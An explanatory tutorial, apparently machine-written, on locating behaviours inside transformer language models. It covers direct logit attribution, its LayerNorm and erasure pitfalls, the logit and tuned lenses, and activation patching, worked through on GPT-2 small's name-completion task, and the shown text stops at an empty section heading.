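# Locating the parts of a language model that drive a behaviour: direct logit attribution, activation patching and head identification

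## Background: how a transformer scores the next word, and what it means to locate a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs by reverse-engineering the computations inside it. An early step in most such work is localisation. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define this as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, leaving aside what those parts compute. The parts can be as small as a single neuron or as large as a range of layers. The behaviour is usually narrow, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues insist that its definition include the set of test sentences, because a component may behave quite differently on a different set.

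Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the methods for locating behaviours in them depend on how a transformer predicts the next word.

### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Models split text differently, and *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on making interpretability tools usable by non-experts, gives the example of "Colosseum", which is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Researchers like to use names such as John and Mary because each is a single token in GPT-2 small, the 12-layer OpenAI model used in much of the early work.

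The model turns each token into a vector (768 numbers long in GPT-2 small) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer then reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Nothing overwrites it, so a layer can erase what an earlier layer wrote only by adding the negative. At the end of the network the stream at a given position is therefore a plain sum:

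$$r = e + \sum_{l,h} a^{l,h} + \sum_{l} m^{l}$$

Here $e$ is the embedding (token plus position), $a^{l,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m^l$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so, ignoring bias terms, $r$ is the sum of 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to a later one. The label L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero. Each head has two halves. The QK half (for "query" and "key") sets where the head attends. It computes a query vector from the stream $x_i$ at the current position and a key vector from the stream $x_j$ at each position up to that point, takes the dot products, and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights summing to one:

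$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The OV half (for "output" and "value") sets what the head copies from the positions it attends to:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the first formula, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ only in the second, so one can study where a head attends separately from what it copies. Elhage and colleagues also show why each head counts as its own term in the sum. The usual description stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products gives the same answer, so each head adds its own vector to the stream.

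An attention head copies from the residual stream at a position, and by the later layers that stream may hold a lot of information unrelated to the token there. A head that attends to a full stop, for example, may be copying a summary of the whole sentence. Neel Nanda therefore warns, in the notebook TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, against reading an attention pattern as a list of the words a head uses.

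An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number (a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. MLP layers have been harder to understand than heads. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their toy models and called this a major weakness of their work.

The model applies LayerNorm before each layer reads the stream and again before the final output. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Researchers can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. The division can't be folded in because the divisor depends on the whole stream, which also makes each component's effect depend a little on all the others. Researchers usually handle this by recording the divisor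 on the actual run and treating it as a constant. Nanda's TransformerLens notebook defends this as an acceptable approximation because the overall scale reflects every component, while only a few directions in the stream matter to any one component.

Finally the model multiplies the normalised stream at the last position by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This yields one number per token, its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole step in one line, with $h_L$ for the stream after the last layer:

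$$y = \mathrm{Softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\,W_U)$$

Apart from a constant, a token's logit is the dot product of the residual stream with that token's column of the unembedding matrix, so it measures how far the stream points in that column's direction.

Newer models differ from GPT-2 in some details. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, that recent models typically encode position in each head's queries and keys, and that their MLP layers often have an extra gating matrix. Models with these changes still have an additive stream.

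### A pair of prompts and a score

Take the prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The natural continuation is "Mary", and GPT-2 small prefers it too. Now make Mary the giver, and the natural continuation is "John". The two prompts have the same number of tokens and differ in exactly one of them, so any difference between the two runs inside the model must come from that one word. With John as the giver, the prompt supplies the clean run; with Mary as the giver, it supplies the corrupted run. ("Corrupted" is a term of art here. Nothing is wrong with the sentence.)

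Researchers track the behaviour with the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here Mary minus John. In Nanda's notebook, the difference is 3.337 on the clean prompt. Changing one name produces the corrupted prompt, where John scores higher and the difference falls by 6.539 to −3.202.

Why not simply use the probability of "Mary"? Part of the answer is arithmetic. Write $z_t$ for the logit of token $t$. The softmax gives

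$$\log p(t) = z_t - \log \sum_s e^{z_s}$$

and the last term is the same for every token. It cancels when one subtracts:

$$\log p(\text{Mary}) - \log p(\text{John}) = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$$

A component that adds the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the prediction, and its contribution correctly cancels out of the logit difference. The difference also determines the ratio of the two names' probabilities, so a difference of 3.337 means the model gives Mary about 28 times the probability of John.

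To predict "Mary", the model must favour a name over an article or a pronoun, as well as choose between the two people. On a close variant of the prompt, in which John hands over a bottle of milk, GPT-2 small gives 70.07% to "Mary", 4.67% to "the", 4.54% to "John" and 4.11% to "them". A component that raised the logits of both names equally would increase the probability of "Mary" by taking probability from "the" and "them", even though it has no bearing on who gets the milk. It would contribute nothing to the logit difference between the names. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) recommend the logit difference for this reason in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, and add that probability can fail to reveal components that push against the right answer.

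This score doesn't measure whatever makes the model expect a name at all, and studying that requires a different pair of tokens. On a single prompt, the score also includes any constant bias toward one name. In GPT-2 small, the learned shift in the final LayerNorm alone raises John by about 1 logit relative to Mary. Averaging over two versions of the sentence, with each name as the right answer once, removes this bias. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe the same method for questions about animals, where half the prompts are about which of two animals is bigger and half are about which is smaller.

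### Total, direct and indirect effect

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the field's vocabulary of cause and effect from causal inference. In their example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. In a graph of this example, one arrow runs from the drug directly to the health outcome, another from the drug to the aspirin, and a third from the aspirin to the outcome.

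- The total effect is the change in the outcome when the drug changes and everything else responds.
- The direct effect is the change when the drug changes but the aspirin stays at its old value.
- The indirect effect is the change when the drug stays as it was and only the aspirin takes the value it would have had under the new treatment.

In a language model, Vig and colleagues treat the prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 small assigns 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" instead of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1, and the total effect, defined as the proportional change in the ratio, is 92.6. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it has under "man". A clinical trial can't do this because nobody can observe the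 same patient both with and without the drug, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same sentence as often as needed. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total in a non-linear network, but for gender bias they roughly did, which surprised Vig and colleagues.

Later work moved the diagram one step along. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, wanted to know whether a head influences the logits itself or does so by way of other heads that read its output. The three nodes are now the head, the components after it, and the output. A head's direct effect travels down the residual stream to the unembedding, and its indirect effect passes through later components on the way. (Wang and colleagues let the direct route run through MLP layers too, so that only other heads count as intermediaries.)

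The two usages can give the same quantity different names. Suppose we replace a head's output with its value on another prompt and let the rest of the network respond. Vig and colleagues would call the resulting change the indirect effect of the prompt through that head. In the diagram that starts at the head, the same change is the head's total effect. Researchers who refer to a head's direct effect are nearly always using the diagram that starts at the head.

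### Taking a component out

Researchers can also test whether a component matters by removing it, which is called ablation. They still have to put some value in place of its output, and the choice of value changes what the test measures.

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), Michel and colleagues introduced it for attention heads in 2019 and found that most of the 144 heads in BERT, an older Google model, contributed little to performance. However, zero is an arbitrary value. Later layers may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset, so removing it can do damage unrelated to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

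Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the effect depends on which prompts are chosen. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as one in which John and Mary go to the shops and a third person gives the bag. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name it was. It also removes the information that one name occurs twice, which an average over the original sentences would have kept. A mean can also be a value that the network never produces. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean falls in the middle, where there are no activations.

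Resample ablation replaces a component's value with its value on a single other prompt, such as the corrupted one. The network really does produce this value, but the replacement removes only the information that differs between the two prompts, and it adds information from the other prompt. With the John and Mary pair, it removes the evidence for Mary and also adds evidence for John. If one head carried the whole behaviour, resampling it would move the logit difference from 3.3 to about −3.2, whereas replacing its value with a well-chosen mean would leave the difference near zero.

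### The order of work

These ideas come from several sources. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist published the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the stream at intermediate layers to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Vig and colleagues brought causal mediation to the field the same year, and Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic set out the additive account of heads and stream in December 2021. In 2022, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues, introduced causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a factual sentence and then restores internal states one at a time to see which bring the answer back. The same year, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, described a circuit of 26 heads for the John and Mary task. A circuit is the set of connected components that carries out a behaviour. Nanda's notebook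 retraces part of that study with quicker methods and arranges the techniques in a practical order. It credits patching to Meng and colleagues, while *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) cites Vig and colleagues and 2020 work by Geiger and colleagues. Researchers still use these tools, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to a kind of model that does not write from left to right.

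Nanda starts with direct logit attribution, which splits the logit difference into the amount that each term in the residual stream adds. This shows which components contribute directly to the answer. Activation patching comes next, and it shows which components the answer depends on. It swaps an activation between the clean and corrupted runs and measures how much the score changes, so it can detect an early component that adds nothing to the logit of "Mary" itself but supplies something that later heads need. To work out which heads are involved and what each one does, researchers then examine attention patterns, OV matrices and the routes between heads.

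*PatchLens* separates observational techniques, which read a model's internal state, from interventional ones, which change it and measure the result. Direct logit attribution is observational. It measures how much a head added to a word's score on a given run, but does not show what would have happened without that head. Attention patterns are also observational, and Kadem and Zheng recount experiments in which researchers altered the patterns drastically without changing the predictions.

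Researchers start at the output and work backwards because the output is the only place where they know in advance what a direction means. Training acts on the logits, and the direction that separates "Mary" from "John" is the difference between two columns of the unembedding matrix. Once researchers have found the heads that write the answer, they look for whatever feeds those heads' queries, keys and values. Wang and colleagues found this the easiest way to uncover their circuit. Starting from the input would probably be much harder, since the early layers compute information for anything the text might require next, and most of it has nothing to do with who gets the bag.

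## Evidence from splitting up the output: direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) can divide the logit difference among a model's components because the final residual vector is a sum, the unembedding is a linear map, and LayerNorm is linear if we hold its divisor fixed.

### The derivation

Write $u_+$ and $u_-$ for the unembedding columns of the right and the wrong token, $\bar r$ for the mean of the entries of $r$, and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation. The final LayerNorm has a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$, so with $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication,

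$$\mathrm{LN}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The logit difference $\Delta$ is the dot product of this vector with $u_+ - u_-$. Moving $\gamma$ to the other side of the product gives a fixed direction, $d = \gamma \odot (u_+ - u_-)$. Now substitute $r = \sum_c c$, with one $c$ for each head, each MLP layer and the embedding. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the centring splits up too:

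$$\Delta = \sum_c \frac{(c - \bar c)\cdot d}{\sigma} + \beta \cdot (u_+ - u_-)$$

Each term of the sum is the DLA of one component. The constant at the end does not come from any component, and cancels when prompts come in pairs with the answers swapped.

This split is exact for the run it describes, because $\sigma$ is a fixed number on that run. Nanda checked it in the TransformerLens notebook on eight prompts, made from four sentences with each of the two people as the giver. Projecting the final residual stream onto $d$ gave an average of 3.552, the same as the model's average logit difference. The split is an approximation only when someone reads a component's term as the amount the score would drop without that component, because removing it would also change $\sigma$.

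Some researchers leave $\sigma$ out. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the dot product of a head's output with the token's unembedding column. All components on a given run share the same divisor, so omitting it doesn't affect their order. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that the divisor varies from one generated token to the next, so unscaled contributions from different steps are not on the same scale.

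### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream is only three numbers long and three components write to it: heads A and B, and an MLP layer M.

$$A = (3,-1,-2), \quad B = (-1,1,0), \quad M = (1,0,-1), \quad d = (1,-1,0)$$

Each output already has mean zero, so it doesn't need centring. The final vector is $r = (3,0,-3)$, with standard deviation $\sqrt{(9+0+9)/3} = 2.449$. The outputs' dot products with $d$ are 4, −2 and 1. Dividing these by 2.449 gives contributions of 1.63, −0.82 and 0.41, so A raises the score the most and B lowers it. The contributions add up to the score of 1.22.

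Without B, the final vector is $(4,-1,-3)$, whose standard deviation is 2.944, so the score is $5/2.944 = 1.70$. These numbers implied that removing B would raise the score to 2.04. The actual score is lower because B had been cancelling part of the stream, so removing it makes the stream longer and LayerNorm divides by a larger standard deviation.

| Component | Dot product with $d$ | DLA | Score without it, scale recomputed | Actual direct effect |
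|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.63 | −1.22 | 2.45 |
| B | −2 | −0.82 | 1.70 | −0.47 |
| M | 1 | 0.41 | 1.22 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 3 | 1.22 | | 1.98 |

M's output points in exactly the same direction as the whole stream ($r = 3M$), so removing it only shortens the stream, and LayerNorm undoes the shortening. M therefore has no direct effect, yet its DLA is a third of the total. The actual direct effects also don't add up to the score, so DLA's convenient additivity depends on freezing the LayerNorm scale.

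### From running totals to single heads

The coarsest way to use the decomposition is to stop the sum early, as the logit lens does with the stream $h_\ell$ at an intermediate layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

This amounts to setting the output of every later layer to zero. Nanda's version in the TransformerLens notebook tracks only the logit difference and divides every intermediate stream by the final $\sigma$. Because the divisor is the same throughout, subtracting one running total from the next gives exactly the contribution of the layer between them. In the toy example, the totals are 1.63, 0.82 and 1.22. If each intermediate stream had its own divisor, they would be 1.85, 1.22 and 1.22, and M would seem to add nothing.

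Judging by the running total on the eight prompts, GPT-2 small cannot pick the right name until layer 7. The attention part of layer 9 adds almost all of the score, and the total then falls. Splitting the score by layer shows that only attention layers matter much. Nanda finds this unsurprising, since the task is mostly to move the right name to the end of the sentence.

A layer's total can hide large contributions from individual heads, since a head that adds 3 and a head that subtracts 3 cancel out. Splitting each attention layer into its heads avoids this. In GPT-2 small, it narrows the candidates to a handful of heads, with L9H6 and L9H9 pushing the output towards the right name and L10H7 and L11H10 pushing it away.

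The same algebra can split a head's contribution by position, because the head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these contributions over spans of the prompt to measure how much of the next token's logit came directly from each of two pieces of text. An MLP layer's contribution can be split by neuron in the same way, since each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector.

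DLA produces a ranked list of the heads that directly raise the answer's logit, a list of the heads that lower it, and the layers at which the answer appears in the residual stream. Activation patching can then focus on a few late heads and the components that feed into them.

It is less clear how long the ranked list should be, because positive and negative contributions cancel. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and divided it into 46,080 components, one for each MLP neuron and each channel of each attention head. The contributions against the predicted token came to a median of twenty times the net total (seven times across eighteen models). He then counted how many components, taken from the largest contribution down, were needed to reach 90% of a prediction. The count is 53 if the prediction is measured by its net score, 11,974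 if by the sum of all positive contributions, and 23,971 if by the sum of absolute values.

Oskin argues for the net score because he thinks the rest is the model carrying and organising its workspace. But by his numbers, the 53 components hold only about 4% of all the positive contributions, so calling them the explanation depends on the rest being background. His evidence that they are special is that removing the highest-ranked components changes the model's prediction far more often than removing the same number at random, which changes it at most 5% of the time.

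### What freezing the scale costs

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from the frozen divisor in a real model. For every head in GPT-2 small they computed the DLA and the actual direct effect on the logit of the correct token. To get the direct effect, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and let LayerNorm recompute its divisor. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, and divided the average gap between the two quantities by the average size of the direct effect. The error was 49%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. (The same calculation on the toy example gives 54%.)

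Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of the model in which a constant replaces every LayerNorm divisor, and there the error was zero. It had to be zero, because the two quantities are the same when there is no nonlinear step between the residual stream and the logits. A copy fine-tuned without that change had an error of 58%, so the fine-tuning itself did not cause the improvement. The change reduces performance only slightly, adding at most about 0.1 to the cross-entropy loss on the filtered test text. But they advise caution in using the altered models as stand-ins for the originals, because their internals are similar but not identical.

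An error of half the true effect sounds bad for DLA. Some algebra suggests that it is less bad for logit differences. Write $\sigma_{-c}$ for the divisor after removing component $c$. Then, for centred outputs,

$$\text{direct effect}(c) = \mathrm{DLA}(c) + \big((r-c)\cdot d\big)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma_{-c}}\right)$$

The error is the score of everything else multiplied by the change in scale. For B in the toy example, it is $5 \times (0.408 - 0.340)$, or about 0.34. When the score is a single raw logit, as in Baroni and colleagues' measurements, the score of everything else is large. On the bottle-of-milk prompt, the logit of "Mary" is 18.09 and its lead over "John" is 2.74, so a given change in scale would move the raw logit roughly six times as far as the lead.

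Oskin found the same problem when removing components. Removal shrinks the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and all the logits grow together. In GPT-2, this made the ratio of measured to predicted effect negative on raw logits, which he rejects as impossible. He therefore measures the target's lead over its strongest competitor. A logit difference has the same advantage, although it still changes with the LayerNorm scale.

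### Contribution and cause

Even with an exact treatment of LayerNorm, DLA would remain observational, because it leaves out how later components' outputs change when a head's output changes. Oskin measured the size of this effect by removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest contributions at the position of the prediction and rerunning the model. If the contributions were equal to causal effects, the target's logit would have dropped by their sum. It dropped by 42%, 50% and 47% of that amount, respectively, because the remaining components compute something different once the others are gone, which is known as self-repair. In his model, then, DLA identifies components that matter but overstates the effect of removing them by about a factor of two.

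Recent papers tend to use DLA to form a hypothesis and an intervention to test it. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer that fills in sudoku-style grids. DLA suggested that certain heads each handle one region of the grid, lowering the logits of digits already present there and raising those of missing digits. Mean ablation supported this. Ablating L4H6, the head for columns 4 to 6, changed the logit by 1.43 on the target cells and −0.17 on the controls. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by how much their projection onto the logit-difference direction changes between two conditions, and states that neither these values nor their sum need match the effect of an intervention.

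### Components upstream of the answer

The sum covers only the last position in the prompt. In the John and Mary sentence, the word that decides the answer is the second "John", four tokens earlier. A head that detects the repeated name there writes that information to the residual stream at that earlier position, so it has no term in the sum. The information reaches the last position only when later heads move it, and DLA assigns the whole contribution to the heads at the end of the chain. DLA can also nearly miss a head at the last position if that head changes only where later heads attend, because its own output need not point towards either name.

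One of Oskin's experiments shows roughly how much this leaves out. At the position of the prediction, he set all but a small set of components to zero and let the remaining ones recompute their outputs. A search that repeatedly restored whatever the remaining components needed as input found sets that still produced the right token, with a median size of eight. When he instead kept the same number of components with the highest direct contributions, they produced the right token for only 7% of predictions. The components that write the answer mostly can't do so without input from other components, few of which rank highly by DLA.

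DLA can also miss the effect of a head near the output. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in mathematical working, found late heads in Google's Gemma that had a DLA of zero, even though ablating them shifted the model's preference between signs. These heads act only through the MLP layers after them.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* ranks the sources of error in a direct-path score by how badly they affect early heads. The LayerNorm scale has the smallest effect. Later heads that amplify or cancel what an early head wrote cause larger errors, and can even reverse the sign of its apparent effect. The error is worst when a head's output points towards the answer only after an MLP layer has transformed it. The paper argues that a learned linear correction could in principle handle the scale and the later heads but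 not the MLP layers. Even for the later heads, this seems to require fixed attention weights, since those weights depend nonlinearly on the residual stream.

### The coding of early layers, and the tuned lens

The logit lens, like any reading of an early component through the unembedding, assumes that early layers represent information in the same directions as the output. It works reasonably well in GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that it often fails in other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers is often the current input token rather than a plausible next token.

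The lens is also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability it gives each vocabulary item over a large sample of text and compared this with the average at the model's final layer. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. For comparison, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size from the same family, differ by 0.0068 bits.

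They identify two causes. The missing later layers would have added something that is not zero on average, so leaving them out gives the unembedding a kind of input it never normally receives. And the directions in which the stream varies drift from layer to layer, so a feature may have one direction at layer 5 and another at the end. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

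$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector stands in for the average output of the missing layers, and the matrix converts layer $\ell$'s representation into the one used by the final layer. With the model frozen, training starts from the identity matrix and runs for 250 steps to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's prediction instead of the true next word, learning facts about language that the model doesn't use does not reduce the loss. The lens's predictions have much lower bias than the logit lens's and are closer to the final output at every depth.

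In GPT-2 small, the choice of lens seems to matter less. A tutorial for the Tuned Lens software applies both lenses to sentences such as "The war lasted from 1754 to 17", where the model should prefer a later year to an earlier one. It tracks how each layer changes the ratio of the probabilities given to the years three after and three before the start date. Most of the gain comes in layers 8 to 11, while the last MLP layer lowers the model's confidence.

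The tuned lens doesn't fix DLA for single components. Each layer has its own translator, so subtracting the reading at one layer from the reading at the next no longer isolates what the layer between them wrote. The lens also shows the output that later layers usually produce from a given state, which depends partly on those layers. To test whether the lens relies on the same features as the model, Belrose and colleagues deleted the directions that most influence the lens. Those directions also had a disproportionate influence on the model's output.

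Oskin objects to the lens because it is a second trained model that someone has to understand. He instead builds a table of tokens for each layer by substituting a token at a fixed position in many contexts and averaging the input to that layer's MLP. When he scored the writing component through the unembedding and the reading component in its own layer's terms, connections between mid-network components looked non-existent, with a correlation of −0.02. Scoring both through his table raised the correlation to 0.28. This is still modest, but the increase shows that reading two components in different codings can make a real connection look absent.

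DLA is still arithmetically correct for an early head, because the head's vector stays in the sum and its dot product with $d$ enters the final logit. But if later layers use information that the vector encodes in some other way, the dot product is a side effect, and later layers may offset its contribution to the logit.

### Erasure of earlier outputs

Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that models reuse space in the residual stream. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the components writing to it have in total, so some components might erase information that later layers no longer need. A component erases information by adding its negative, so DLA would record a contribution from the component that wrote the information and an opposite one from the component that erased it, even though the two nearly cancel.

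Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head whose output undergoes exactly this. Their model, GELU-4L, has 4 layers and a stream 512 numbers wide. To track how much of a head's output $b$ is still present in a later state $a$, they used the projection ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means none of it remains along its own direction. Over 300 samples of training text, the ratio for L0H2 rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer write in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they remove a median of 90.7% of its output.

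Opposite directions alone don't show that the layer-2 heads are responding to L0H2, so Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from those heads' value inputs and left everything else unchanged. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91, which means the six heads read L0H2's output and write back its negative.

They next measured how this affects DLA. At every position in 30 text samples, they took the model's two most likely next tokens and computed how much L0H2 and the layer-2 heads contributed to the difference between those two tokens' logits. For the layer-2 heads, they counted only the part of the output that came from reading L0H2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the fitted slope was −0.61, which means that the layer-2 heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average.

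Janiak and colleagues found the adversarial examples by searching for tokens whose unembedding directions line up with L0H2's output. They chose four and wrote a prompt for each that makes it the natural next token. One prompt is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than for "top". Another is a sentence about going to university at Michigan, where the logit for "State" is 1.89 higher than for "University". DLA attributes a substantial share of the difference to L0H2 in each case.

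L0H2 raises the logit for "bottom" relative to "top" regardless of its input. Replacing that input with 300 unrelated passages of the same length hardly changed the head's DLA. If its contribution had depended on the sentence's information that the object was at the bottom of the cupboard, the replacement should have eliminated it. Four other heads with high DLA on these prompts lost much of their contribution under the same treatment, so the test can detect heads that use the context.

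Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that this is one head in one small model, and they chose the four tokens to be misleading. They advise averaging over prompts with different right answers, since a head that always favours "bottom" will push towards the wrong answer whenever the right one is "top". The paired design in Nanda's notebook already does this. Averaging does not help when the erased information depends on the prompt, for example if an early head writes the correct name and a later head removes it after it has been used.

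Erasure seems to occur beyond GELU-4L. In his 12-layer model, Oskin found that a vector written before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction at the output, compared with up to eight tenths for one written in the last third of the network. High DLA values are therefore less reliable for very early components than for late ones. Removing LayerNorm wouldn't prevent erasure, since adding a negative copy is already a linear operation.

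Janiak and colleagues also recommend running activation patching alongside DLA, because patching includes the effects that pass through later components. The two can be run in either order. García-Carrasco and colleagues first use patching to find the part of GPT-2 small that predicts three-letter acronyms. They then generate acronym prompts that the model gets wrong and use DLA within that part to find which components push towards the wrong letter.

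## Evidence from intervention: activation patching

Activation patching changes a component's output and lets the change affect everything downstream, so it can detect the heads at earlier positions that direct logit attribution misses.

### The procedure and the score

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set the method out as a short routine. For the pair of prompts in which either John or Mary is the giver, it goes like this:

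1. Write two prompts that have the same number of tokens and differ only in the detail of interest.
2. Run the model on both, and store the activations and the logit difference from each run.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored value from the clean run.
4. Let the later layers compute as usual from the altered state.
5. Measure the new logit difference, then go back to step 3 with the next activation.

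The prompts need equal lengths so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The patching score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after the patch, the score is $(1+2)/(4+2) = 0.5$. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores can fall outside this range. For example, patching a head that lowers the right answer's logit might take the difference from −2 to −3, which gives a score of −0.17.

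Unlike direct contributions, patching scores are not shares of a total. For example, if head A feeds head B and only B feeds the output, patching A repairs B's input and therefore the output. Patching B also repairs the output, so both heads score 1.

A patch can also get a moderate score by damaging the model's computation. Suppose it carries no information about who gets the bag but leaves the model unable to tell the two names apart. The logit difference then goes to about zero, which gives a score of 0.33 in the example above and would give 0.49 with the values from Nanda's notebook. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this, because the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability and almost any damage will lower it. They advise checking the two answers separately. A patch that carries the information should raise the model's score for "Mary", not just lower its score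 for "John".

### From layers to heads

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces of the model and then splitting up the ones that matter. The largest piece is usually the residual stream at one layer and one position. Patching it replaces everything that earlier layers wrote there.

Some scores in the map are known in advance. Patching the changed word's position before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so the score is exactly 1. Patching the final position after the last layer also gives exactly 1, because the logits depend only on that vector. Any position before the changed word scores 0 at every layer, because tokens can't attend to later tokens and the two runs are identical up to that point. Elsewhere in the map, if the score drops at one position and rises at another between two layers, attention heads between those layers must have moved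 the information.

A high score for the residual stream doesn't show which component wrote the information, because the stream carries it until something uses or erases it. Researchers therefore next patch the output of each attention layer and each MLP layer, which restores only what that layer added. They then patch individual heads in the attention layers with high scores. Once only a few candidates are left, they usually use path patching, which confines a patch to chosen routes between components.

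This order also saves computing time, since each patch takes one run of the model per prompt pair. For a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, the sweeps have these sizes:

| What is patched, at each position | Number of patches |
|---|---|
| Residual stream at the start of each layer | 180 |
| Attention and MLP outputs | 360 |
| Single heads | 2,160 |
| Single MLP neurons | 552,960 |

Patching each head at all positions at once takes only 144 runs, and the few heads that matter can be split by position afterwards.

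Patching several layers together can have a different effect from the sum of patching each one alone. In their study of factual recall, Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this with patching the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. In GPT-2 XL, with Meng and colleagues' noise and metric, the peak from joint patching was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers respectively. Single layers showed only a weak peak, around layer 15. Restoring a whole window may keep corrupted information from coming back in between its layers, or the layers may do something together that none of them can do alone. In either case, the effect should be attributed to the window as a whole, and Zhang and Nanda recommend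 trying single layers first.

The place where information takes effect can also differ from the place where the model's weights store the ability to produce it. *Weight Patching* (2026) runs the same prompt through a base model and a specialised version of it, then patches activations from the specialised model into the base model. It treats the results as evidence about where relevant information takes effect during a run, such as where it is routed or combined. To look for where the ability is stored, it patches parameters instead.

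### Denoising and noising

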